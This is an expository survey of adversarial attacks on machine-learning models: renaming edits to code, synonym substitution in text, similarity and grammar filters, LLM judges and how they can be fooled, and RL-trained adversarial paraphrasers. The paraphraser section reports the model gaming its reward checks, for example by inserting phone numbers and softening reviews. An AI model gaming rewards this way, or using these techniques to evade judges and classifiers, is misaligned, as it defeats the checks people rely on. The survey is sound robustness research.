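Many published edits do not preserve behaviour as claimed. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 94 supposedly safe edits in 28 publications and implemented 39 of them. They checked up to 20 edited functions per edit by hand and found that 23 of the 39 edits changed what the code did.

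### Four constraints on edits to real objects

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) names four kinds of constraint that someone should define before attacking a real object, such as a program.

| Constraint | Meaning | Example from the counting function |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The edits that the attacker can make automatically | Renaming a variable, adding an unused one |
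| Preserved semantics | What must stay the same | The number returned for each list |
| Plausibility | The result must look genuine to a person | `zebra` is an odd name for a count |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The edit must survive any processing before the model sees it | A tool that deletes unused variables removes `spare` |

Semantics can be preserved by construction, as in the proof above, or relative to a set of tests. In the second case, two programs count as equivalent if they behave alike on every test, so a difference on an untested input goes unnoticed. (The card payments that Kireev and colleagues edited only had to be feasible, with no requirement to preserve meaning.)

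A proof of equivalence covers only the second row of the table. Renaming `passed` to `failed` preserves behaviour just as renaming it to `zebra` does, but it would mislead anyone reading the code. Equivalence also preserves the correct label only when that label depends on behaviour alone. If a model judges the code's readability or authorship, renaming a variable can change the correct label.

### Changing one name

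*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) describes attacks on code2vec, a network that predicts the name of a Java function from about 200,000 possibilities. The attacks used functions that the network had named correctly, taken from popular open-source projects. Each attack could either rename one variable or add one.

The attack is white-box and uses the gradient to estimate which new variable name would increase the network's error most. It then makes the change and checks the prediction. If the prediction is still correct, it repeats from the new name. The search follows the two most promising names at each of two steps, so it tests at most six names per variable. It also checks that a new name isn't already in use.

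The table shows how often the predicted name changed. The random attack had the same number of attempts.

| Edit | Random names | Names chosen with the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Rename one variable | 65.9% | 94.0% |
| Add one unused variable | 45.1% | 78.2% |

In one example, code2vec predicted the name "sort" for a sorting function with 98.5% confidence. Renaming `array` to `ttypes` changed the prediction to "contains", and adding an unused variable called `upperhexdigits` to the original function changed it to "escape", both with more than 99.9% confidence.

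The attack worked less well against two networks that predict which variable belongs in a gap in the code. Renaming an unrelated variable changed the prediction in 42.0% of cases for one and 16.5% for the other. These networks had at most five variables to select from, so far fewer wrong answers were possible.

A simple defence against renaming is to replace every variable name with the same "unknown" symbol before passing the code to the network. The network's input is then identical for every choice of names, so renaming provably cannot change the label. Jia and colleagues found that a similar defence fails for synonyms, because chains of near-synonyms link "good" to "bad". Variable names don't have this problem, since a program does the same thing whichever unused name a variable is given.

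The defence lowers accuracy, because names carry useful clues. Yefet and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, a score out of 100 that rises when the network predicts the right words in a function's name and falls when it adds extra ones. On functions where the original network scored 100, a network retrained without variable names scored 90.4. They also report complete robustness to added variables, but the proof doesn't cover that edit, because a new declaration still changes the network's input.

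A tester could instead get a certificate for each function separately. Yefet and colleagues also trained a version of code2vec that recognises 10,000 names and treats all others as the same unknown symbol. Testing every possible new name for one variable would therefore take 10,001 runs. If the prediction stayed the same in all of them, that would prove that renaming the variable could not change it.

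An unusual variable name can also reveal an attack, so another defence masks the variable whose vector is furthest from the average of the other names in the function, if the distance exceeds a threshold. Without retraining, this cut the success rate of renaming attacks from 94.0% to 25.7%, and F1 fell only to 97.9. However, the attacker in this test didn't know about the defence. An attacker who did could have searched for names that fit in better.

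### Combining several edits

In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) let the attacker apply a sequence of edits from a list of eight, including renaming, adding code that never runs, and replacing `true` with an equivalent expression. The attacker first chooses the sequence, leaving blanks for any new names or strings, and then uses the gradient to fill them.

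The researchers prove that finding the worst sequence of edits of a given length is PSPACE-hard in general, or at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Eight possible edits give 32,768 sequences of length five, not counting the different ways to fill in any blanks, so the researchers tested a random sample.

The table shows F1 scores for recurrent networks that predict the names of Java functions. The second network trained on functions with the worst single edit the attack could find.

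| Training | No edits | One edit | Five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.3 | 17.2 | 9.8 |
| Against single edits | 37.8 | 32.8 | 29.7 |

Training against one edit also helped against five edits, which is useful because training against longer sequences would be much slower. But the search doesn't try every sequence, so sequences it missed could lower both networks' scores further.

Some of the most damaging edits are also those that least clearly preserve behaviour. Against a second network, inserting a print statement lowered F1 by 10.2 points and wrapping the function in an error handler lowered it by 7.8, while renaming a local variable lowered it by only 2.5. A print statement changes the program's output, and an error handler changes what the caller receives when an error occurs, unless it passes every error on.

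Attacks can still work without print statements. *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used six of the same edits on Python functions and optimised both where to make them and which names to insert. With edits in up to five places, the attack changed 51.7% of the words that the network had predicted correctly. Removing print statements from the list of edits reduced this to 51.2%.

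### Language models

Large language models can also be sensitive to the names used in code. *SoK* (2025) tested several as vulnerability detectors on 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions in C and C++. Renaming attacks worked against all of them, and a model's accuracy on the original code was a poor predictor of its robustness.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, asked 14 models to predict the output of short Python functions. Running the code gives the correct answer, though this isn't a labelling task. The researchers replaced the names in each function with common ones from unrelated projects and confirmed that each function's output stayed the same. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98.4%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 99.2% to 75.8%.

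Names may not be the main explanation for the GPT-5.2 result. The model's accuracy fell to 76.2% when the researchers kept the original functions but added instructions about errors and data types to the prompt. It may have memorised the public benchmark in its usual form, so that any change to that form disrupted its recall.

### Equivalent programs that no list covers

The proofs above work for particular edits. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave the same. This follows from Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute.

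No checker can correctly decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. For any program P, one can write a second program that runs P, discards its output and returns 0. This second program is equivalent to one that returns 0 immediately exactly when P eventually stops. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

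An attack that needs a guarantee must therefore rely on a list of proven edits, and any such list, however long, misses some equivalent programs. For example, the counting function could count the marks below 50 and subtract that number from the total number of marks. This always gives the same answer, but no sequence of renamings and added unused variables would produce it.

Researchers can use a wider range of edits if they test whether a program's behavior is preserved instead of proving it. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) collected common kinds of rewrite from real software projects, such as moving repeated instructions into a shared function. They propose using these rewrites to slow down attackers who use AI agents to look for flaws in published code. They had a language model apply the rewrites to programs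 with known flaws. They then ran each program's own tests, compared its outputs with the original's on inputs collected over 48 hours of automated testing, and checked that the flaw was still there. They acknowledge that these checks don't guarantee equivalence.

An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol found an input that triggered the flaw in 63.3% of attempts on the original programs. Its success rate fell to 45.0% after standard edits such as renaming and adding dead code, and to 36.8% after the wider rewrites. The standard edits were also much easier to undo. When the researchers told the agent which kind of edit they had used, its success rate rose by 25.9 percentage points on the standard edits but by only 3.5 on the wider rewrites.

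## Synonym replacement: why meaning and fluency are hard to guarantee

English has no exact rules like those behind the proofs for source code, so attacks that replace words with synonyms filter their edits with proxy constraints, such as a minimum similarity score. Their developers have usually said that the edits preserve meaning, but when other researchers checked with human readers, the edits often did not.

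### Four constraints on an edited text

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) distinguish four kinds of condition that an edited text may have to meet, and illustrate them with edits to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | Requirement | An edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "summer's" becomes "winter's" |
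| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammatical errors | "compare" becomes "compares" |
| Overlap | Few characters change | "summer's" becomes "5umm3r's", with other misspellings |
| Non-suspicion | Readers don't suspect that anyone altered the text | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

The constraints depend on the attacker's situation. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, while someone sharing a pirated document may not need to avoid suspicion, because the readers know about the alterations and don't mind. A program can measure overlap exactly by counting the changed characters, but it can check grammar only against the rules it has, and meaning and suspicion depend on how people read the text.

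### What readers thought of the edits

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and an older genetic algorithm, both of which were supposed to satisfy all four constraints. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 successful edits and showed each one, next to the original, to ten people. These people rated how much they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The researchers required an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70.

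TextFooler changed one description of a film from "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike." The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, but most readers would probably also consider the edited description negative.

Many earlier studies asked people how similar the two texts were. This wording matters because, as Morris and colleagues point out, people tend to call two texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning is different.

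LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of the genetic algorithm's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as putting "a" or "an" before a plural, which occurred 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the edited texts. One edited text described "a grates, lanky flick". People shown a mixture of original film reviews and TextFooler's versions could tell which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

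A later, larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), surveyed 378 adults about the output of nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants labelled each text as positive or negative, said whether they thought a computer had altered it, and rated from 1 to 4 how well an edited text preserved the meaning of its original.

| Attack | Readers gave the correct label | Readers suspected alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
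|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov and colleagues | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| All nine | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Unedited texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

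For BAE and CLARE, readers did little better than guessing. Both attacks use a language model to find substitutes that fit the context. Fitting the context is a poor test of meaning, because "good" and "bad" both fit in "The food was …".

Readers mislabelled 28% of the edited texts and 11% of the unedited ones, so the edits account for about 17 percentage points. The figures for suspicion are probably higher than they would be in ordinary reading, since readers knew from the questionnaire that a program had altered some of the texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues also sampled evenly across edit sizes, up to 40% of the words, which may overrepresent heavily edited texts. FGA and IGA could change at most 20% of the words, which may partly explain why they have the two highest scores for meaning.

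### Thresholds that match human judgement

Morris and colleagues then tried to fix TextFooler by making its filters stricter. They asked people to judge pairs of words and pairs of texts with a range of similarity scores. On average, people agreed that the meaning was preserved when the word vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 and the text vectors had a similarity of at least 0.98. TextFooler's threshold for words had been 0.5. The adjusted attack kept TextFooler's search method, used the new thresholds and rejected any edit in which LanguageTool found a new error.

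| Dataset | Meaning rating, original filters | Meaning rating, strict filters | Success, original filters | Success, strict filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI entailment | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI entailment | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Success fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset. The threshold for words had the largest effect. Without it, success rose again to between 53% and 87%, while removing the threshold for whole texts raised it to between 23% and 45%. Removing the grammar check made a difference of less than two percentage points. (Yoo and colleagues' comparison of edit spaces also found that the rules for acceptable edits affect success more than the search algorithm does.)

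Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are relatively robust to current synonym attacks when the edits have to preserve meaning and grammar. This is plausible, but a low attack success rate doesn't prove it, because the greedy search can miss valid examples and strict thresholds reject some good replacements along with the bad ones. An average rating above 4 also doesn't mean that every edit preserves the meaning.

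Training on invalid edits can also harm a classifier. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples from 9,595 film-review sentences, and the strict version produced 825. Adding TextFooler's examples to the training data lowered the classifier's accuracy on unedited reviews, while adding the strict version's slightly raised it. Neither set made the classifier significantly more robust.

### Most of the replacements are not synonyms

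*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examines the individual words that attacks substitute. It starts with PWWS, which takes its substitutes from WordNet. WordNet lists separate synonyms for each sense of a word, but PWWS puts them all in one list. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and the matching synonym is "commend". The list also includes "urge" and "advocate", which are synonyms of "recommend" in the sense of pushing for something, even though "I highly urge it" makes no sense.

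Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in 4,140 news texts. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the word's original sense, while 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, such as a different tense. These shares are approximate because the program that identified each word's original sense may have made mistakes. WordNet also draws fine distinctions between senses, so a synonym for a neighbouring sense may sometimes be acceptable. Even so, these figures make it hard to call PWWS a synonym attack.

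Other attacks get their candidates from word vectors or BERT. For each word that TextFooler had replaced in a set of news texts, Chiang and Lee counted how many of the top 30 candidates were of each type.

| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
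| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Nearly all the candidates fall into the last column. Chiang and Lee didn't ask people to rate these words, so some might still be acceptable in context, but most of the examples they print are unrelated to the original word. The quality of the finished text therefore depends on the filters, and they tested three.

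The first was similarity between word vectors. They measured how well it separates synonyms with the right sense from each other type of word, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.98 against antonyms, because the developers of these vectors had moved antonyms apart. It scored only 0.63 against synonyms with the wrong sense. It scored 0.43, worse than chance, against other forms of the same word, because a form like "recommends" tends to be closer to "recommend" than a synonym like "commend" is. Raising the similarity threshold can therefore remove true synonyms and leave changes of tense or number.

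Similarity between whole texts was even less useful. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in each news text, using one type of replacement at a time. The sentence encoder, which turns a text into a vector, gave texts with antonyms much the same similarity scores as texts with synonyms. Even when the replacements were random common words, the similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, and attacks often set the threshold at about 0.85 or lower. The encoder gives similar vectors to texts that share most of their words, even if the remaining words reverse the meaning.

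One test of the grammar checker LanguageTool used 1,039 news texts in which the tool had found no errors. An average of 4.37 verbs per text were then changed to incorrect forms, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text.

These results cast doubt on Morris and colleagues' strict version of TextFooler, in which LanguageTool had detected no new grammatical errors. Chiang and Lee found that its edits were often ungrammatical changes of word form. The high similarity threshold favours such changes, and the grammar checker misses many of them. The thresholds were based on human judgement, but the search still found ungrammatical edits that passed the filters.

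### Why meaning resists proof

No known procedure decides whether two English texts mean the same thing, and sameness of meaning has no exact definition. The closest standard is human judgement, but people disagree. In Morris and colleagues' survey, ten people rated each edit by choosing one of five answers, and only about five of them chose the most common one. This overstates the disagreement somewhat, since "agree" and "strongly agree" count as different answers. Still, a proof that an edit preserves meaning would first have to specify whose judgement to use.

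Checking each replacement separately isn't enough either, because acceptable replacements can combine badly. In the invented sentence "The old farmer booted the pail", an attacker can replace "booted" with "kicked" or "pail" with "bucket". Either change alone preserves the meaning, but together they give "The old farmer kicked the bucket", which most readers would take to mean that he died. For a text of 100 words with ten substitutes each, a person could check each replacement on its own in a day or two, but not every pair of replacements.

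Small changes in meaning also add up. Replacing "adored" with "liked" and "superb" with "good" turns a rave review into a lukewarm one. Similarity scores can drift in the same way. Suppose a program compares each new version of a text only with the previous version and requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. Each step can turn the text's vector by up to 11.5 degrees, so five steps can turn it by up to 57 degrees and reduce its similarity to the original to 0.54. A program can avoid this by always comparing the new version with the original. But many attacks, including TextFooler, compare only a window of about 15 words around the latest replacement, so the check doesn't limit the total change to a long text.

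Finally, an edited text's correct label depends on the task. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes Modern English from Early Modern English, the English of Shakespeare's time. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but can change the correct label. Conversely, replacing "pizza" with "pasta" in a glowing restaurant review changes the facts but not the sentiment. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, readers recognised the correct label about as often in texts edited by Kuleshov and colleagues' attack as in unedited texts, but the attack scored only 2.09 out of 4 for preserving meaning. Someone testing a sentiment classifier might accept those edits, but someone testing a fact-checker should not.

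### Search collects the filter's mistakes

An attack can produce mostly invalid adversarial examples even if its filter is usually right. Suppose the filter wrongly accepts 5% of invalid edits, and the search tries 500 invalid edits on one text. About 25 will get through, and if any of them changes the label, the search can return an invalid adversarial example.

Suppose the search also tries 20 valid edits and the filter accepts 18 of them. Invalid edits are more likely to change the classifier's label, because changing a text's meaning often changes its correct label. If 40% of the accepted invalid edits change the classifier's label, but only 5% of the accepted valid ones do, over 90% of the apparent successes will be invalid, even though the filter rejects 95% of invalid edits.

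A more thorough search tries more candidates, so it finds more invalid ones that the filter accepts. When one search algorithm succeeds more often than another with the same filter, some of the extra successes may be invalid. The filter's mistakes also follow patterns. If it misses one kind of edit, such as a wrong verb form, a search can use that kind of edit in many texts.

Some attacks are designed to change the text as much as the similarity filter allows. *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* (2025) describes a word-replacement attack that repeatedly measures the similarity between the edited text and the original. Whenever the score is above the threshold, the attack chooses replacements further from the original, so the finished text is likely to be close to the lowest similarity allowed.

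Studies differ on how much this matters in a related setting, where a program judges whether a chatbot's answers are harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that attacks that make many attempts benefit disproportionately from the judge's false alarms. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) used a human check and found that repeated attempts were often less affected than single ones. The two results are compatible because repeated attempts also create more chances for real success, so the effect depends on how rare real successes are compared with the judge's mistakes.

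### What can be proved and what is wanted

A validity guarantee for natural language can cover any condition a program can check. In each row of this table, the edit satisfies the provable condition but not the one a tester wants.

| Provable | Wanted | An edit that satisfies only the first |
|---|---|---|
| At most two characters change | The text still describes the same thing | "bear" becomes "beer" |
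| WordNet lists the new word as a synonym | The new word fits this sentence | "I highly recommend it" becomes "I highly urge it" |
| The similarity scores exceed TextFooler's thresholds | The opinion stays the same | "hardly memorable" becomes "just memorable" |
| LanguageTool reports no new errors | The text is grammatical | A verb changes to a wrong form that the tool misses |

In the first example, from *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues attacked CLIP, a model that represents text and images as comparable vectors and that many image generators use to interpret prompts. The attack could insert, delete or replace at most two characters. It chose the edits that moved the prompt's vector furthest from its original position, in the hope that the generator would draw something unrelated.

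One prompt described a grizzly bear with grass in the background. The attack made exactly two edits, changing "bear" to "beer" and "grass" to "brass", and the generator drew a picture that matched the new words. A tester who assumes that two typos can't change the meaning would count this correct picture as a large error. In other examples, the attack changed "stop sign" to "shop sign" and "bananas" to "bandanas".

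Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore adopted a rule from earlier work to prevent edits from creating new English words. Their program accepts an edit only if it reduces the number of dictionary words in the text. This excludes "beer" and "shop". In the bear prompt, "grizzly bear" and "grass" then became "!rizzly bear" and "grads". The program accepted "grads" because the dictionary doesn't contain the abbreviation. The rule is an improvement, and a program can guarantee that every edit follows it, but the guarantee depends on a particular dictionary, and a reader may know words that the dictionary lacks.

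### Better scores and vetted word lists

Calibrating the thresholds against human ratings made TextFooler's edits much better on average. But a calibrated threshold applies only to the encoder and the kind of text used to set it, and no threshold can help if the score doesn't distinguish good edits from bad ones.

Chiang and Lee suggest using encoders that are more sensitive to small changes in meaning, but progress has been uneven. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose encoders failed a simple comparison involving negation. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) found that only some encoders could separate sentences with the same meaning from sentences with different meanings. A threshold might work with a good encoder, but a tester would have to check the encoder first.

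Language models may contain the information that similarity scores lack. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that cosine similarity distinguished synonyms from antonyms poorly, while a small classifier trained on the models' internal activations did much better. This suggests replacing the similarity score with a classifier for the specific relation, although a search could then look for that classifier's mistakes.

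Another approach is for a person to vet a list of possible replacements in advance and delete the bad ones. A program can then guarantee that every replacement comes from the list. Targeted work of this kind can help. In Chiang and Lee's count, the specially adjusted word vectors kept antonyms out of the candidates. Choosing synonyms by sense would also remove "urge" from the review.

A carefully vetted synonym list would leave an attack with far fewer options, so more searches would fail. Chiang and Lee found that 30 candidates from word vectors included an average of only 0.22 synonyms with the right sense, or about one for every five words replaced. Vetting also wouldn't rule out "the farmer kicked the bucket", because each replacement in that sentence is a valid synonym.

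A language model can suggest replacements that fit the whole sentence. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that people and GPT-4 both rated edits made this way well above those of earlier word-replacement attacks. These ratings suggest that the edits are better on average, but they don't guarantee the quality of any single edit.

### Human review

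People can judge meaning directly, but they are slow and expensive. Morris and colleagues paid $0.06 per rating and collected ten ratings for each text, or $0.60 per text. At that price, rating 1,000 finished texts costs $600, and rating 500 candidates during the search for a single adversarial example would cost $300. People therefore usually rate only the finished texts.

If reviewers reject the one text that a search returned, another edit of the same original might still be valid, so counting the attack as a failure could make the classifier look more robust than it is. Resuming the search after each rejection would be better, though it would take more time and give reviewers more chances to accept an invalid edit by mistake.

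Most studies have people review a sample. *PromptRobust* (2023) first adjusted the attacks' settings to preserve meaning, then had five volunteers judge 100 edited prompts. They found at least 85% acceptable for every type of attack. For *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), three people checked 300 texts rewritten to fool detectors of AI-generated text and found that at least 92% were fluent and on topic. Staying on topic is a weaker requirement than preserving meaning, because a review rewritten to mean the opposite is still on topic.

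Checking a random sample of an attack's output can support a statistical claim about the whole output, but it can't prove that every text is valid. Even if reviewers found no invalid texts in a random sample of 300, the true share of invalid texts could be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. The result also applies only to the attack and settings that produced the sample.

Automatic tools are a poor replacement for human reviewers. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, participants saw grammatical errors in 38.9% of the edited texts, while LanguageTool found errors in 17.7%. When participants compared the edited texts with the originals, they said that 40.6% contained new errors. Some may have been counting awkward wording as an error, but awkward wording can also reveal an edit.

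### Language models as judges

Researchers now often use a large language model to check whether two texts mean the same thing. The model can process a whole sentence and costs much less than ten human ratings, so an attack can use it to check every candidate.

A language model can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two people judged 150 examples. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The model scored 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other, while the two people scored 0.63 with each other. Flash-Lite is a small model, so a stronger one might do better, but it isn't clear what a much higher score would mean when people agree only this well.

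Judges do well when the condition is narrow and the edits are mild. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typing errors, extra spaces and paraphrases to test questions for language models. They counted an edit as valid if the correct answer stayed the same and the question kept all the information needed to answer it. A language model judged 100 examples for each combination of test and edit, and three experts also checked the kinds of edit most likely to cause problems. Overall, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. However, the edits came from fixed rules or ordinary paraphrasing, not from a search for edits that make a model fail.

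Language models can be unreliable filters for harder edits, such as those that must change one property of a text and leave another alone. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, used two models to filter edits of this kind. In one test, the edits had to change a restaurant review's opinion of the food but not its opinion of the service. People had written these edits, and the dataset's labels confirmed that they met the condition, but only 41% passed both models' checks. The models also checked fluency and other changes of meaning, so some of the rejections were probably right, but a filter this strict is likely to discard many usable edits.

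Strictness didn't remove all the bad edits either. In another test, a language model added or removed negations in product reviews, for example by changing "doesn't work" to "fails". The two judges accepted 58% of these edits. Two language models then reread the accepted edits and flagged between 12% and 22% of them for changing the opinion, its strength or a fact, or for being broken in some other way. Klein also reports only poor to moderate agreement between the judges.

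A judge's answer can depend on how the researcher words the instructions. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording them made judges less consistent on all four tasks tested, with the largest effect on judgements of coherence. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found low agreement between versions of the instructions that human annotators considered equivalent. This is a problem for a tool meant to check whether two texts mean the same thing. Researchers could also get a more favourable result by trying several wordings and reporting only one.

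Judges can also be attacked. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested ten judge models and found that no model family was robust to every attack. In one example, a tiny edit to the text raised the judge's score from 9.3 to 10. An attack that uses a judge as its filter can fool the judge without being designed to, because the search keeps whatever the judge accepts. Even if a judge wrongly accepts only 2% of invalid edits, about ten out of 500 invalid edits will get through.

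A tester can reduce this problem by keeping a second judge out of the search and using it only on the finished texts, so the search can't directly select that judge's mistakes. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used two judges in this way to check paraphrases, and the second rejected only about 1% to 2% of those the first had accepted. But those paraphrases didn't come from a search for a changed label. Both judges were also OpenAI models, so they may make similar mistakes, and an edit that exploits one of these would pass both checks.

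## Trained paraphrasers and language models: wider rewriting without optimality guarantees

A paraphraser, a model trained to restate a sentence in other words, can turn "the plot bored me" into "I found the story dull" in one step, which replacing words one at a time will rarely do. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) started with a paraphraser built on T5, a language model that converts one text into another. They trained it further until many of its paraphrases changed a classifier's label.

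### The reward

They used reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a numerical reward for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. The paraphraser writes a paraphrase x′ of each training text x. If V is the resulting fall in the classifier's probability for the correct label, the reward is

r = max(0, min(10, 35 × δ × V))

where δ is 1 if the paraphrase passes every check and 0 if it fails any of them. There are five checks:

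- An entailment model must give less than a 20% probability that the paraphrase contradicts the original.
- The two texts' vectors must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.
- A model that recognises acceptable English must give the paraphrase a probability of at least 50%.
- The lengths must be within 30 characters of each other.
- The paraphrase can't begin or end with a contrasting phrase such as "however", unless the original does.

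A fall in probability from 90% to 70% earns a reward of 7, and any fall of 29 percentage points or more earns the maximum of 10. The reward doesn't depend on whether the label changes. With two labels, a fall from 95% to 60% earns 10 but doesn't change the label, while a fall from 55% to 45% changes it and earns only 3.5.

Training then adjusts the reward:

R = r − b − 0.4 × D

Here b is the average reward for a recent set of paraphrases of the same text, so the model isn't rewarded just because a text is easy to attack. D measures how far the model has drifted from the original paraphraser. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for the paraphrase to the original's, averaged over the paraphrase's tokens. Training makes the paraphrase more likely if R is positive and less likely if R is negative.

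Suppose a paraphrase has a reward r of 7, b is 4, and the new model is about 4.5 times as likely as the old one to write each token. D is then 1.5, and R is 7 − 4 − 0.6 = 2.4. If the same paraphrase had been too long, R would be 0 − 4 − 0.6 = −4.6. The drift penalty is meant to keep the text coherent, but it has little effect at first. When b is 0, D would have to reach 25 to cancel a full reward. The penalty matters more once b has risen close to r.

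### Success rates and query counts

The trained model generates 48 candidates for each test text, and the attack succeeds if at least one passes the checks and changes the label. Roth and colleagues attacked small models related to BERT, using film reviews and financial news texts of up to 32 tokens. They applied the same checks to several word-level attacks. The table gives success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets.

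| Attack | Film reviews | Financial news |
|---|---|---|
| Original paraphraser, best setting | 30.6% (48) | 21.4% (48) |
| Trained paraphraser | 85.5% (48) | 88.1% (48) |
| TextFooler | 67.7% (52) | 50.9% (72) |
| BAE | 65.2% (53) | 60.4% (76) |
| IGA, a genetic algorithm | 86.9% (512) | 76.1% (860) |
| Beam search with replacements, insertions and deletions | 93.9% (976) | 91.2% (1,331) |

On financial news, the trained paraphraser nearly matched the strongest search attack while using a small fraction of the queries. On average, 19.6 of its 48 candidates per text were adversarial for film reviews, and 27.6 were for financial news. On a third dataset, where the classifier sorts questions into six types, the paraphraser beat the same beam search by 95.8% to 91.2%.

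The 48 queries do not include those used in training. In each pass through the film reviews, the model writes one paraphrase of each of the 2,972 training texts. It then writes 48 candidates for each of those texts and for 367 validation texts, to update b and measure progress. Each pass therefore takes up to 163,000 queries, and training could run for 100 passes. The beam search would need about 350,000 queries for all 359 test reviews, so three passes of training could use more queries than the search. The real number may be lower, because a paraphrase that fails a check earns 0 whatever the classifier's output, so it doesn't need a query. Even so, the method saves queries only for someone who attacks many texts.

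Results also varied widely between training runs. For each setting, Roth and colleagues kept whichever of three runs did best on the validation texts. They then chose the setting for this comparison by its results on the test texts, which favours the paraphraser somewhat.

### The phrases that Roth and colleagues banned

Roth and colleagues added the last two checks because the model earned rewards in unintended ways during training. The length check was meant to stop it from writing very short sentences, and the ban on contrasting phrases was meant to stop it from softening reviews by putting "although" at the start and "nonetheless" at the end. The model also inserted phone numbers, switched to French for a few words, and repeated "and" to fill space.

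The ban didn't stop the softening. For a film review that complained of unlikable characters, all eight of the trained model's printed beam-search candidates end with "but there is something" or a cut-off version of it. For a report that a company would cut up to ten jobs, all eight describe the company as successful in cutting them. A contradiction check is unlikely to flag this change, since a company that succeeds in cutting ten jobs has still cut them, but an investor might read the new sentence as better news.

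Three of the researchers checked examples based on 41 financial texts without knowing which method had produced them. They found that 59% of the trained model's examples kept the original sentiment, compared with 50% for the beam search. All of the original paraphraser's examples kept it, but that model rarely changed the classifier's label. Dozens of successful candidates for the same text may not help much, because they often rely on the same phrase and would be invalid for the same reason.

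### Which guarantees survive

The trained paraphraser still has a validity guarantee if a program filters its finished output and returns only texts that pass all five checks. A word-replacement search that applies the same checks as it goes has the same guarantee. In both cases the guarantee covers only the proxy constraints, and a text can satisfy those and still change how people read it, as the job cuts example shows.

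An attack can reach more acceptable rewrites if it filters only the finished text. Suppose an attacker wants to change "an absorbing film" to "a gripping film". Changing one word at a time first produces either "a absorbing film" or "an gripping film", and a search that checks grammar at every step rejects both. A paraphraser avoids this problem by changing both words at once.

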